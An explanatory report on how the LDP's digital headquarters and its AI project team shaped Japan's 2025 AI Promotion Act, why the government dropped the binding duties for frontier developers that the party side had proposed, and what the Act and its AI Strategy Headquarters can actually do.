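# The LDP digital headquarters and Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025

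## What is the LDP's digital headquarters, and how can a party body shape a law?

Japan's first law on artificial intelligence is the AI Promotion Act ("the Act"), whose longer official title refers to the research, development and use of AI-related technology. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it on 28 May 2025. The Act sets goals, requires a national AI plan and creates an AI Strategy Headquarters under the Prime Minister. It contains no penalties, though in November 2026 the government published an outline of an amendment that would add penalties and binding duties. One of the early calls for AI legislation came from a policy body of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the Headquarters for the Promotion of a Digital Society ("digital headquarters"), which is not part of the government.

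The LDP has governed Japan almost continuously since it was founded in 1955, and its president is usually the Prime Minister, as Sanae Takaichi is now. In February 2026 the party won more than two-thirds of the seats in the House of Representatives, the stronger of the Diet's two chambers, according to Adnkronos' *LDP Still Halfway to Regaining Trust* (2026). It was much weaker when the Act passed. In *国会改革に関する中間提言* (2025), issued one day before the vote, the cross-party reform group Reiwa Rincho described the cabinet of the time as the first minority government in thirty years. A bill then needed votes from other parties, but it still had to get through the LDP first.

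### The party's review of government bills

Most Japanese laws begin in a ministry. According to an older study by JCIE, a Japanese policy institute, bureaucrats drafted and the cabinet sponsored close to 90 percent of laws. Before the cabinet submits a bill to the Diet, it gets the LDP's approval under a custom known as *jizen shinsa*, or prior review.

Officials take their draft to the responsible panel of the party's Policy Research Council, where LDP lawmakers question them and can ask for changes. If the panel agrees, the bill goes to the General Council. Nishikawa (2016), in *自民党総務会の研究*, calls the General Council the LDP's highest organ in practice, though the party convention is formally the highest. The cabinet then adopts the bill and sends it to the Diet. By that point LDP members have in effect committed their votes, so most of the bargaining within the majority is over before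 the formal debate starts.

The usual explanation for prior review, as the political scientist Oku (2016) reports in *自民党結党直後の事前審査制*, is that it pre-empts debate and brings the executive and the party into line. Japanese cabinets also have little control over the Diet's timetable, so it is risky to submit a bill that their own side might pick apart.

The custom rests on an informal agreement, which the Japan Times' *LDP policy panel calls the shots, not Diet* (2004) dates to the late 1960s. Oku's *事前審査制の起点と定着に関する一考察* (2014) notes that histories usually cite a 1962 letter from Munenori Akagi, then chairman of the General Council, to the chief cabinet secretary. Both dates are probably too late. Oku (2018) found from the lower house's official bulletin that the LDP government introduced the procedure in 1955 and that bills were passing through it smoothly from 1959.

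A dispute over criminal procedure in the spring of 2026 illustrates how much a party panel can change a bill before it reaches the Diet. The Justice Ministry had drafted a bill that let prosecutors keep appealing court decisions to grant a convicted person a retrial, and only called on courts to finish such appeals within a year. On 15 April, LDP members withheld their approval, many of them demanding a full ban on the appeals, according to Jiji Press' *LDP Forgoes Approval of Retrial System Revision Bill* (2026). Four weeks and several redrafts later, the ministry had given up its main point, and the party's judicial panels accepted a version that basically barred the appeals. The LDP's coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, agreed the same day, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Ruling Parties OK Retrial System Reform Bill*. The General Council followed on 14 May, with cabinet adoption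 planned for the next day, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Ruling LDP Formally OKs Retrial System Reform Bill*.

The digital headquarters belongs to the same Policy Research Council. It can write its own proposals, which become party policy once the council approves them. Since ministries will later need the party's consent for their bills, they have good reason to listen to the party's specialists early.

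### The digital headquarters and its AI project team

The lawmaker Takuya Hirai led the digital headquarters in 2023. On 3 February that year, about two months after the release of ChatGPT, it set up a Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AI (the "AI project team"). The chair was Masaaki Taira, who was already running a sister team on web3, internet services built on blockchains. Akihisa Shiozaki was the AI project team's executive director, according to a CNET Japan report that the blogger nishio reposted in *We won't build the Battleship Yamato anymore*.

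Taira later moved from the party into government and back. The conference biography T4I's *Masaaki Taira* lists three former ministerial posts: digital affairs, cyber security, and digital administrative and fiscal reform. None of these was the AI portfolio. When the Act passed, Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for science and technology policy, presented it to the government's outside experts, according to the minutes in Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). But Taira was in the cabinet at the time, and as Digital Minister he received the digital headquarters' yearly proposal on 20 May 2025, eight days before the final vote, according to Digital Agency's *We received a proposal on "Digital Nippon 2025* (2025).

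Under Takaichi, Taira returned to party work as a senior deputy head of the digital headquarters and chair of its AI and web3 Subcommittee. The crypto exchange bitbank's *平将明議員、高市内閣下で引き続きAI・Web3の担当者に* reported both appointments. By 2026, the subcommittee had taken over writing the AI white papers. Shiozaki's later role in the field was also in the party. He was leading the headquarters' new web3 working group in March 2025, according to Coinlive.

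The team worked mainly through hearings. It held seven before its first white paper and another 34 by April 2024, with guests who included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. An annex to the LDP's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) lists 26 more meetings between October 2025 and April 2026, including sessions with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. Most of the sessions were with companies and ministries. On 23 October 2025 the Cabinet Office presented an outline of the national AI plan that the Act requires, and on 10 December it presented a full draft, so party lawmakers could comment while officials were still writing the plan.

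Outsiders also help with the drafting. The lawyer Sanbe (2023) notes in *AI White Paper* that the first white paper included recommendations from Sanbe's own working group. Four of the seven members of the 2026 working group are attorneys. One of them, Atsushi Okada of the law firm Mori Hamada & Matsumoto, appears to be the Okada who sits on the government's AI Strategy Council. That council's chair, the University of Tokyo professor Yutaka Matsuo, spoke to the party's subcommittee in February 2026. With so few specialists involved, it is hard to tell whether an idea shared by the party and the government started with one or the other.

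The party's secrecy makes it harder still. In 2023 the LDP appointed ten people in their twenties as "reverse mentors" to advise it. In their proposal, *デジタル社会推進本部の組織及び運営に関する提言*, they praised the quality of the experts and junior lawmakers' freedom to speak. They also complained that the digital headquarters published hardly any of its materials, that good discussions stayed inside the ruling party, and that nobody could tell what became of the problems it identified. The party keeps speakers and their remarks confidential to encourage open argument.

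One episode is well documented. On 19 December 2025 the subcommittee issued an urgent proposal on the AI Safety Institute, the small public body that writes safety guidance and evaluation methods for AI. LDP's *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025) asked the government to take the British institute as its benchmark and to double the staff from 30 to 60 as a first step. It also asked for secondees from every ministry and salaries above civil service rates. On the same day Prime Minister Takaichi told ministers to aim for a staff of 200. The Cabinet Office then prepared slides titled *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, a title that presents the government's measures as a response to the subcommittee. The slides set the party's requests beside the Prime Minister's instructions and list 8.8 billion yen from a supplementary budget, new pay rules and requests for secondees as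 the follow-up.

That shows real access, but it is weaker evidence that the party had the idea first. The institute's director and the Cabinet Office had briefed the subcommittee three weeks earlier, and the proposal urges the government to make proper use of the supplementary budget. Lawmakers and officials seem to have been working on the plan together.

The names of these bodies are easy to confuse, especially in translation. The membership list in the Digital Agency's *デジタル社会構想会議の開催について* (2026) shows that the governors' association has a headquarters with the same Japanese name as the LDP's.

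| Body | Belongs to | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters for the Promotion of a Digital Society (digital headquarters) | LDP, under the Policy Research Council | Writes the party's digital policy |
| AI project team; by 2026 the AI and web3 Subcommittee | LDP, under the digital headquarters | Holds hearings and writes the AI white papers |
| Digital Society Promotion Headquarters | National Governors' Association | Speaks for the prefectures on digital policy |
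| Digital society panel (デジタル社会構想会議) | Government, run by the Digital Agency | Outside members discuss the national digital plan |
| AI Strategy Council | Government, set up in 2023 | Outside experts advise on AI |
| AI Strategy Headquarters | Government, created by the Act | The Prime Minister and all ministers direct AI policy |

### The white paper of 2023

Up to 2023 Japan had handled AI through soft law, meaning guidelines and standards that businesses follow voluntarily. Hard law means statutory duties that the state can enforce. The chronology in CSIS (2025), a study from a Washington think tank, lists several examples of soft law: the Cabinet Office's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI and the communications ministry's AI Utilization Guidelines, both from 2019, and the economy ministry's governance guidelines from January 2022. A country can pass a statute on AI and still rely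 on soft law if the statute imposes no enforceable duties on companies. The Cabinet Office's slides, written after the Act, still put Japan under "soft law" and the European Union under "hard law".

The AI project team released a draft of its white paper at the end of March 2023, less than two months after the team was formed. The white paper called for a new national AI strategy and a central function in government to steer AI policy. It also recommended that the government study legislation only for the gravest harms, in three areas: serious violations of human rights, national security, and interference in the democratic process. It did not propose a general code for AI developers.

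The team wanted to go beyond soft law because Europe and the United States were moving towards their own rules, and Japan risked diverging from both if it relied on guidelines alone. A weakness of this argument is that it depended on what other countries did next. The European Union passed a binding AI Act, but the United States went the other way, and the Cabinet Office's slides now describe the American approach as non-regulation. An argument based on harms that guidelines had failed to prevent in Japan would have held up better.

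On 9 May 2023 the team gave its paper to Fumio Kishida, then Prime Minister, according to a party news item that the same blogger, nishio, reposted in translation in *AI web3 White Paper*. Taira announced that the Policy Research Council had approved it along with a companion paper on web3, and that both were "now LDP policies". The approval made them the party's position but did not legally bind the government.

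In the same month the Cabinet Office set up the AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts, which quickly published a first summary of the issues. The council partly filled the central role that the white paper had wanted, but it could only advise. Two years later the Act created a body that includes the whole cabinet, as the Cabinet Office's bill summary, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, sets out. The government also drafted a strategy, which Digital Watch's *Japan's draft Integrated Innovation Strategy 2023* describes as a plan to build up domestic generative AI while dealing with risks such as copyright infringement and leaks of confidential information.

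The government did not follow the party's lead on legislation. According to CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*, the council's summary kept voluntary efforts by business as the immediate aim. In June 2023 the council told two ministries to merge their existing guidelines and update them for generative AI. The resulting AI Guidelines for Business of April 2024 are also soft law. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, reported a view from early discussions in the new government bodies that AI was advancing too fast for regulation to keep up, which helps to explain the caution.

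The party describes its own influence more confidently. LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024) calls the team's first white paper the "Big Bang" of AI in Japan. The 2026 edition lists proposals that became policy, including the AI Strategy Council, the business guidelines, the Act itself and the Hiroshima AI Process, the talks on advanced AI that Japan launched as G7 chair in 2023. According to PR Times (2026), Taira told a conference in May 2026 that the project teams he sets up more or less turn into national policy.

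The order of events supports some of this. The white paper called for a steering body, and the council appeared within weeks of the draft. But ChatGPT had alarmed the ministries as well as the party, and Japan was about to host the G7, so the government had its own reasons to act that spring. It is odd to count the guidelines as a success for the white paper, which called for moving past guidelines. The Cabinet Office traces the AI Safety Institute to an instruction Kishida gave at the AI Strategy Council in December 2023, and doesn't mention the party. The government took longest to act on the request to study legislation, convening an expert group only in August 2024, six months after members of the AI project team's working group had presented a draft law.

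## What law did the party propose, and why did the government choose a lighter one?

On 16 February 2024, five members of the AI project team's expert working group presented the team with an outline for a "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI (tentative name)". Four of them, Tonomura, Okada, Maruta and Koyano, were attorneys, and the fifth, Naoto Ikegai, was a law professor at Hitotsubashi University. They signed it as volunteers from the working group, so it was not party policy. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute (2024), in *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law"*, called it a "private proposal". The outline is a set of slides without draft articles, and it leaves many points undecided.

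### The draft of February 2024

The main worry behind the proposal was that Japan would have no legal power over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, while other major powers did. The EU had agreed on its AI Act, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. China already had binding rules for generative AI. In the United States, the Commerce Department had just proposed that American cloud providers report on the training of powerful models, with criminal penalties for breaches.

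They described two ways this could hurt Japan. In the first, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process offers a powerful model in Japan, and the government knows nothing about its training data or security. In the second, an American or European model causes an incident, and its developer deals first with the authorities that have legal powers, so Japan gets less detail and gets it later.

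The duties in the draft would have applied only to developers that the state designated for building foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) "of a certain scale and purpose". The draft did not set the threshold, but listed parameter counts, training data and whether a model is general-purpose as possible measures. It also left open whether the state should designate companies on its own initiative or have them notify it first, and whether to punish companies that failed to notify it. It raised the option of limiting the law to models used in services offered in Japan. According to Atsumi & Sakai, the draft was not intended to cover small models or startups.

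A designated developer would have had to set up systems to:

1. test AI for safety in particularly high-risk areas, using both its own staff and outsiders (red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave);
2. share information about risks with other companies and the government;
3. invest in cybersecurity to protect unreleased weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
4. get third parties to find and report vulnerabilities;
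5. tell users when generative AI is in use;
6. publish what its AI can do and where its limits lie;
7. promote research on the risks AI poses to society.

The list closely follows the eight voluntary commitments that fifteen companies had made to the US government in 2023. The draft left out only the last, a promise to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges. The leading American developers had therefore already promised to do most of this, and the draft would have added a Japanese authority that could check whether they did.

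The statute would have stated each duty only in general terms, and companies or industry associations would have written the detailed standards and codes of conduct. Lawyers call this approach co-regulation. The proposal cited the EU's technical standards and Japan's own law on the transparency of digital platforms as models. A company can revise a code faster than the Diet can amend a law, but developers may write lenient rules for themselves. The proposal did not settle how to prevent that. It included as open questions whether other interested parties should help write the codes and whether private bodies should certify compliance.

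The draft's supervision rules were its strictest part. Designated developers would report regularly to the state or to a third party such as the AI Safety Institute. The state would review the reports, publish its assessment and, in some cases, demand corrections. It could also hear outside views. After a breach or an incident, it could order further reports and inspect a company's premises.

The proposal included administrative fines and criminal punishment but left the amounts for later. It is not quite clear what would trigger these penalties. The detailed slide attaches them to breaches of reporting duties and of orders, while the summary slide refers more broadly to "duties and orders". On the narrower reading, a developer with weak cybersecurity would face punishment only after ignoring an order to improve it. Even on the broader reading, the proposed law was lighter than the European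 one. It did not ban any kind of AI or require a licence before release.

### What the party adopted in April 2024

Eight weeks later the AI project team published its second white paper, the LDP's 2024 white paper, which kept the volunteers' idea of a law but left out most of the detail. It treated voluntary risk management under the business guidelines as the basis of AI governance in Japan. The team also asked the government to create a "minimum necessary legal framework" for models with extremely high risks, drawing on the thinking in the volunteers' draft.

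An annex reproduces the draft's one-page summary, which includes fines and inspections, but the recommendations mention neither. They leave the government to work out which models the law should cover and what the duties should be, in light of developments abroad and the Hiroshima AI Process. The paper's commitment to legislation also varies. The opening chapter calls only for considering minimal legislation, while the chapter on safety describes legal duties on safety and transparency as necessary for AI that could endanger the public.

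The same paper set the goal of making Japan "the world's most AI-friendly country". The team saw no conflict between this goal and binding duties, because it expected people and companies to use AI more readily if they felt safe. But it had tied the law's content to what other countries did, which gave the government an easy reason to choose a lighter law if those countries changed course.

### How the duties dropped out of the government's plans

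The government first responded in detail in May 2024, in a paper its AI Strategy Team wrote for the AI Strategy Council. The team observed that the EU and the United States were placing legal requirements on developers of large, risky models and that Japan had nothing similar. It suggested examining whether Japan needed a law for "high-impact, high-risk" developers to supplement its guidelines. If so, the law could set out the basics of risk management and disclosure, and a body such as the AI Safety Institute could write the detailed rules with companies.

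This is recognisably the co-regulation of the party draft, but the officials presented it only as an option. They also listed objections to it, which were compliance costs, a chilling effect on business, and the difficulty of enforcing rules online against developers who ignore them. Hiroki Habuka, a CSIS fellow, later wrote in CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* that both the party draft and the May paper recommended new regulation of large models. This is accurate for the draft but overstates the May paper's position.

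The AI study group held its first meeting on 2 August 2024, jointly with the AI Strategy Council. Three of the draft's five authors attended, Tonomura and Ikegai as members of the study group and Okada as a member of the council. Sanae Takaichi, then minister for science and technology policy, opened the meeting and said Japan now needed to consider whether to legislate. Prime Minister Kishida closed it by setting out four principles: balancing risk and innovation, flexibility, compatibility with international rules, and proper procurement and use of AI by the government. He also wanted guidelines to remain the basis of Japan's approach.

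The minutes, *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), record a disagreement among unnamed members over regulation. One thought new regulation should be restrained, but still proposed that model developers report on their risk management regularly and after any serious incident, with the state monitoring them. Another warned that if Japan's rules were stricter than America's, there would be no advantage in developing AI in Japan. A third said that foreign companies lost interest in the business guidelines once they heard there was no penalty. That member also favoured restraint, but thought Japan might need the force of law to obtain information from developers.

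Over the next six weeks the group heard from fifteen people and organisations. Nine were companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, NTT and the Japanese AI developer Preferred Networks. After 12 September, the group did not meet again until 26 December, when it discussed a finished draft of its report.

The group's draft report of December 2024 no longer included the duties for frontier developers. The group recommended using existing laws first and regulating by statute only where companies' voluntary efforts were unlikely to work. It also proposed a new law that would give the government a central steering body and a national strategy, and let it ask companies for information and cooperation. Developers would in principle assess the risks of their own systems. If AI caused serious harm, the government would investigate, advise the companies involved and inform the public.

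The group reasoned that Japanese companies generally take compliance seriously, so a new rule might make them hold back more than it required. Legislators also need time to define a rule with penalties precisely, and AI changes quickly. Even without penalties, the group argued, a statute can influence companies by stating their responsibilities. It noted that other countries set thresholds by computing power or number of users, but that some high-performing models no longer depend on size, and concluded that the right criteria needed further study.

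That last point is a weak reason for dropping the duties. Officials had already warned in May that size might not indicate capability. The party draft had not fixed the criteria, so the state could have designated developers by measured capabilities or case by case.

The public sent 4,557 comments during the four-week comment period. According to the secretariat's account in *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), about 2,000 individuals wrote more than 4,000 of them, mostly about disinformation and regulation. Another 340 came from 38 companies and organisations, many of which asked the government to limit investigations and certification and to keep its rules consistent with those abroad. The secretariat made some additions but told the members that the substance had not changed.

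The members approved the text on 4 February 2025 without objection. Tonomura, Ikegai and Okada all attended, so three of the people who had proposed inspections and fines a year earlier accepted a plan with neither. Their reasons do not appear in the minutes. However, the final report's summary recommends further study of the legal system, to deal with future risks, once these measures are in place. The cabinet approved the bill on 28 February, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025).

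### Where the party stood meanwhile

The digital headquarters' next large paper, *デジタル・ニッポン 2024*, came out on 21 May 2024 and focused on data strategy. Its successor, "Digital Nippon 2025", came out almost three months after the cabinet approved the bill, far too late to affect the bill's basic design.

The bill itself is the best evidence of the party's position. Under the custom of prior review, the cabinet would not normally have submitted it without the LDP's approval, so the party at least accepted the lighter version, though this does not show whether the party asked for it. Taira, by then Digital Minister, told members at the February meeting that the aim of being the most AI-friendly country was unshakeable, and did not mention binding duties for developers.

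*Japan's light-touch regulatory plans back 'most AI-friendly nation' ambitions* (Sakamaki, 2025) connected the planned law with that aim. The connection is fair, but the slogan can't explain the move to a lighter law, because the party had already used it in April 2024, in the same paper that asked for binding rules.

### Why did the government choose the lighter version?

Habuka offers several explanations for the lighter law: the nature of AI risks, the limits of current safety testing, deregulation under Donald Trump, and the LDP's loss of its lower house majority in October 2024. Habuka knew the party's side first-hand, having appeared before the AI project team with the AI Governance Association five days after the volunteers presented their draft.

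Donald Trump's election in November 2024 probably strengthened an existing preference for a lighter law. Trump had promised to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and the Japanese draft report appeared seven weeks after the vote. But a member of the panel had already warned against stricter rules than America's in August, when Biden was president. Trump's revocation of the order on 20 January 2025 cannot have caused the lighter design, because the draft report was public by the end of December and still described the order as current policy.

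The study group's main argument was that existing laws already applied to most AI risks. Its report contains a table that matches these risks with Japanese statutes, for example fraud by cloned voice with the Criminal Code. In the final version, the only risk without a matching law is that humans lose control of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as a person. The December version also listed no law for the risk that people despair and kill themselves after becoming absorbed in conversations with AI. The group later added the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention, although that law does not specifically regulate chatbots.

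The table also doesn't address the purpose of the party draft. Most of these laws apply after someone has done harm. The volunteers wanted the state to know, before any harm occurred, what a powerful model could do, and criminal law doesn't provide that information. The study group recognized the need for information but chose to rely on companies' cooperation.

Japan's slow adoption of AI was a strong motive for a law that promotes it. According to government figures, 9 percent of individuals in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46 percent in the United States and 56 percent in China. According to the Cabinet Office's bill summary, Japan ranked twelfth in private AI investment in 2023, with about $0.7 billion compared with $67.2 billion in the United States. It is less clear why lagging behind would be a reason not to impose duties on a handful of frontier developers, especially as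 foreign companies supply most of the generative AI used in Japan.

The surveys in the study group's report could even support a stricter law. Only 13 percent of Japanese respondents thought current rules made AI safe to use, and 77 percent wanted regulation. Among people with little interest in using generative AI, 22 percent said proper monitoring and auditing would change their minds. That fits the project team's argument in April 2024 that rules would encourage use.

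The outcome suited business, and one member told the February meeting that the business world wanted to support the report. But the companies submitted their written comments after the design was in place, and the record of the earlier hearings does not show who persuaded whom. Habuka criticised the study group's discussions as closed and non-transparent.

Little evidence suggests that the change of prime minister mattered much. Shigeru Ishiba replaced Kishida in October 2024, but Kishida had never committed to duties for developers. In early 2025, when the Chinese model DeepSeek caused alarm, Ishiba promised to speed up legislation under which the government would first issue guidance, then take stronger measures if guidance failed. The lost majority is a more plausible factor because it made a contested bill harder to pass, but opposition parties do not necessarily want weaker rules.

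Japan's officials most likely preferred guidelines from the start and needed a strong reason to depart from them. The case for legal duties in both the party draft and the May paper had relied heavily on the claim that Europe and America were moving toward them, and after November 2024 nobody could count on America to do so.

### The party's claim of credit

In its 2026 white paper, the LDP counts the Act among its proposals that became policy, with some justification. The party asked for AI legislation before the government had decided whether to legislate. In 2024 it also called for a stronger steering function in government, and the volunteers' draft included state support for research, training and AI use alongside its duties for developers. All of that has a counterpart in the study group's plan.

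In April 2024, the party asked for a legal framework with binding duties for extremely risky models, but the government left those duties out of the Act. When Kiuchi presented the Act in June 2025, he said the bill was based on the study group's report, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. In April 2026, the party's AI and web3 panel urged the government to study penalties for businesses that ignore requests for information, the Miami Herald reported.

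## What does the Act do, and what powers does its AI Strategy Headquarters have?

The law that grew out of the study group's plan has 28 articles, most of which set out what the state must do. The Diet passed it on 28 May 2025. It was promulgated on 4 June, and Articles 1 to 17 took effect the same day. The Act came fully into force on 1 September, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). This second stage covered the chapters on the national plan and the headquarters, which the government had allowed itself up to three months to bring into force.

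### Purpose, principles and duties

Under Article 1, the Act's purpose is to promote AI research, development and use to improve people's lives and develop the economy. The stated purpose does not include safety.

Article 2 defines AI-related technology broadly. In the government's English translation, the term covers technology that artificially substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement, along with the information systems that use it (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*, 2025). This includes spam filters as well as frontier models. Unlike the 2024 party draft, the Act sets no threshold for size or capability, and it has no risk classes like those in the European law. The broad definition does little harm as long as no penalty depends on it, but a law with fines would need a narrower one.

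Article 3 sets out the Act's basic principles, most of which aim to strengthen Japan's position in AI. Japan should keep the ability to develop AI itself, partly for national security, support AI from basic research through to everyday use, and take a leading role in international cooperation. The fourth paragraph covers risks. It states that AI used for wrong purposes or in inappropriate ways could facilitate crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. It therefore calls for transparency and other necessary measures, but does not specify who has to be transparent about what.

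The Act's firmest duty on private parties is in Article 7, under which anyone who develops or provides products or services that use AI, or who uses AI in business, "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. They should also try to make active use of the technology. A restaurant that takes bookings through a chatbot has the same duties as the company that built the model. Universities, research institutes and ordinary citizens only have to "endeavor" to cooperate. The Act doesn't define cooperation or attach any consequence to refusing it.

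Articles 11 to 17 list what the national government has to do in return. It is to support research, make computing facilities and data sets widely available, train specialists, educate the public and take part in writing international norms. Two of these articles matter most for governance:

- Article 13 requires the government to establish guidelines in line with international norms. Slides that the minister Minoru Kiuchi presented in July 2025, now on the Foreign Press Center Japan's website, identify the Hiroshima AI Process as the model and expect businesses to cooperate.
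- Article 16 requires it to collect information on AI trends, analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and give guidance and advice based on the results.

A clause in the supplementary provisions requires the government to review how the Act is working, in light of international trends and social change, and to take any measures it finds necessary, but sets no deadline.

### What the state could do about a harmful AI service

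Suppose a company runs an image generator, and users make fake nude pictures of their classmates with it.

The government could start by asking the company how the service works and what safeguards it has. Article 16 tasks the government with investigating, and Article 7 obliges the company to cooperate. The AI Strategy Headquarters could also approach the company under Article 25, which lets it ask anyone for help if it finds this "particularly necessary". But the company could refuse without being fined, and the Act gives officials no power to enter its offices or seize its records.

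After analysing the case, the government could advise the company to block certain requests or check its users' ages. It could also warn other businesses and the public. The government's one-page summary, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*, lists "guidance, advice and announcement" among the basic measures. The Act neither provides for nor forbids naming a company. A well-known firm might well give in to a public warning, but an anonymous operator abroad would have little reason to.

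Article 16 ends by allowing "other necessary measures", but it would be hard to base an order on those words because the Act has no procedure for issuing one and no penalty for disobeying it. The government therefore can't use the Act to make a company retrain its model, take a service offline or compensate victims.

It has to turn to other laws for that. The government designed the Act to work alongside the Criminal Code and the laws for particular industries. Police could investigate the people who made or spread the pictures if they broke criminal law, and victims could sue for damages. How well this works depends on the type of harm. The July 2026 draft of the second AI Basic Plan, which the Cabinet Office prepared for the headquarters, calls for officials to write guidelines on how tort law applies to cloned voices and to consider whether Japan needs new legislation, which suggests that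 the existing law is not clear enough.

Personal data law is stricter than the AI Promotion Act. *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reports that the Diet revised the law on 10 July 2026 to make data easier to use for AI development while strengthening safeguards against misuse. Under the bill as the draft plan describes it, companies could pass on personal data without consent if the recipient used it only for AI development that counts as producing statistics. Companies that broke the conditions would face financial surcharges. The AI Promotion Act would impose no such payment on a developer for what its model produced.

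### How the government has used Article 16

The government began two investigations under Article 16 before the headquarters existed, and presented the results on 12 September 2025. One covered AI that makes sexual deepfakes, and the other covered AI used in hiring and staff evaluation.

For the deepfake study, officials examined about 50 web apps that reportedly could produce such images. Only a few still could. According to the Cabinet Office's slides, cloud providers had cut off the apps for breaking their terms of service or told the operators to disable the function. Downloadable software was a bigger problem. Officials found at least 10,000 image and video programs online, some able to make sexual deepfakes, with manuals simple enough for secondary school pupils to follow. A nonprofit that helps victims told officials that the targets were shifting from celebrities to ordinary people.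 It had seen more cases in March and April, possibly because people were misusing photos from graduation albums.

Officials also acknowledged that they had probably not seen the full extent of the problem, because the images mostly circulate in closed online groups. They concluded that the harm was likely to grow and that ministries should keep investigating and consider countermeasures. In the study, only the cloud companies took effective action, by enforcing their own contracts.

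For the employment study, officials interviewed several leading developers of personnel systems and several companies that used them, and found no major problems. The developers described steps they took to keep their systems fair, and the users said that people made the final decisions. This evidence is thin because firms willing to talk to the government may be more careful than others, and according to the slides, some newer interview systems may be designed without enough attention to fairness. AI was also still uncommon in this field in Japan, where its rate of use in staff evaluation was 11 percent, compared with 36 percent in the EU and 90 percent in the United States. The government again decided to keep monitoring the field.

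Labour law gave workers a way to press for information about AI before the Act existed. The slides mention one dispute in which a trade union wanted a company to disclose how it used AI in evaluations. The union took the case to Tokyo's labour commission as an unfair labour practice, and the two sides settled in 2024.

In a third case, in January 2026, the government asked X Corp to immediately improve its AI service Grok, which could generate sexualised images. Kimi Onoda, then minister for AI strategy, said X had not replied, according to The Vibes' *Japan launches probe into X's AI service Grok over inappropriate image concerns* (2026), citing Reuters. It is unclear whether the request was made under Article 16, but it faced the same difficulty as the hypothetical case above.

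By October 2026, members of a government working group were saying that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 was only partly effective. A month later, the government outlined an amendment that would strengthen state powers and introduce penalties, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026).

### The AI Strategy Headquarters

Articles 19 to 28 create the headquarters within the Cabinet. The Prime Minister chairs it. The Chief Cabinet Secretary and the minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and every other minister is a member. At least three people have been minister for AI strategy since the headquarters first met: Kiuchi, Onoda and, by November 2026, Toshiharu Furukawa, who is also Digital Minister.

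The headquarters drafts the AI Basic Plan and promotes its implementation. It also proposes other important measures and coordinates the ministries. Its formal powers are modest. It can request documents, explanations and opinions from ministries, local governments and public corporations, and it can ask private parties for cooperation. It doesn't license AI systems or decide complaints, and the Act doesn't transfer any ministry's powers to it.

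The headquarters' real authority comes from its membership. A ministry can hardly ignore a plan that its own minister helped to adopt, or an instruction that the Prime Minister gives in front of the whole cabinet. The headquarters therefore has much more power over the bureaucracy than over AI developers.

The headquarters first met on 12 September 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's official record and the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *AI Strategic Headquarters* (2025). That meeting lasted twenty minutes. At the third, on 19 December, the ministers took ten minutes to approve a set of guidelines and a draft national plan, so they were evidently ratifying work that others had done.

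Much of that work takes place in the Cabinet Office, whose science, technology and innovation secretariat supports the headquarters. Two other bodies sit beneath it:

- The promotion council brings together officials from across the government, with the AI strategy minister in the chair. The Cabinet Office's founding document lists about forty members, including two police bureau chiefs and officials from the Fair Trade Commission, the Imperial Household Agency and the casino regulator.
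- The expert panel advises from outside. It first met on 19 September 2025 under Yutaka Matsuo, who had also chaired the AI Strategy Council. Its members include executives from Sony, NEC and the AI developer Sakana AI, as well as the director of the AI Safety Institute.

The older AI Strategy Council could only advise ministers, and the Act doesn't mention it. Experts still give advice, but ministers are the members of the new headquarters and have a legal duty to produce a plan. The Cabinet Office's minutes list five experts at the council's meeting in June 2025, and all five also attended the new panel's first meeting, according to its official record. Naoto Ikegai was at that first meeting too. He and Atsushi Okada, one of the five, had helped to write the 2024 party draft.

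### The guidelines and the first AI Basic Plan

On 19 December 2025 the headquarters adopted the guidelines that Article 13 requires. They are soft law, and their title translates roughly as "Guidelines for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research, Development and Utilization of AI-related Technology". The government has since prepared more detailed guidelines consistent with them, according to the draft of the second plan.

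Under Article 18, the headquarters drafts the AI Basic Plan, the Prime Minister asks the cabinet to approve it, and the government then publishes it. The cabinet approved the first plan on 23 December.

The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) has four policies: to use AI more, to develop it in Japan, to make it more trustworthy, and to adapt work and education to it. Each policy has a list of measures and the ministries responsible for them. For example, the Digital Agency leads the spread of generative AI in government offices, and the economy ministry leads a study of who should be liable when AI causes damage. The privacy commission was assigned to get an amendment of the personal data law to the Diet soon, and the amendment became law in July 2026. This is probably the plan's clearest result so far, though the commission may well have pursued the change anyway.

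The plan has only one numerical target, which is to roughly double the staff of the AI Safety Institute, with the British institute's staff of about 200 as a benchmark. It sets no goal for how many people or companies should use AI, or for private investment, even though Japan's low levels of both were a main reason for the Act. Under the plan, the government will instead choose "appropriate benchmarks" and monitor them.

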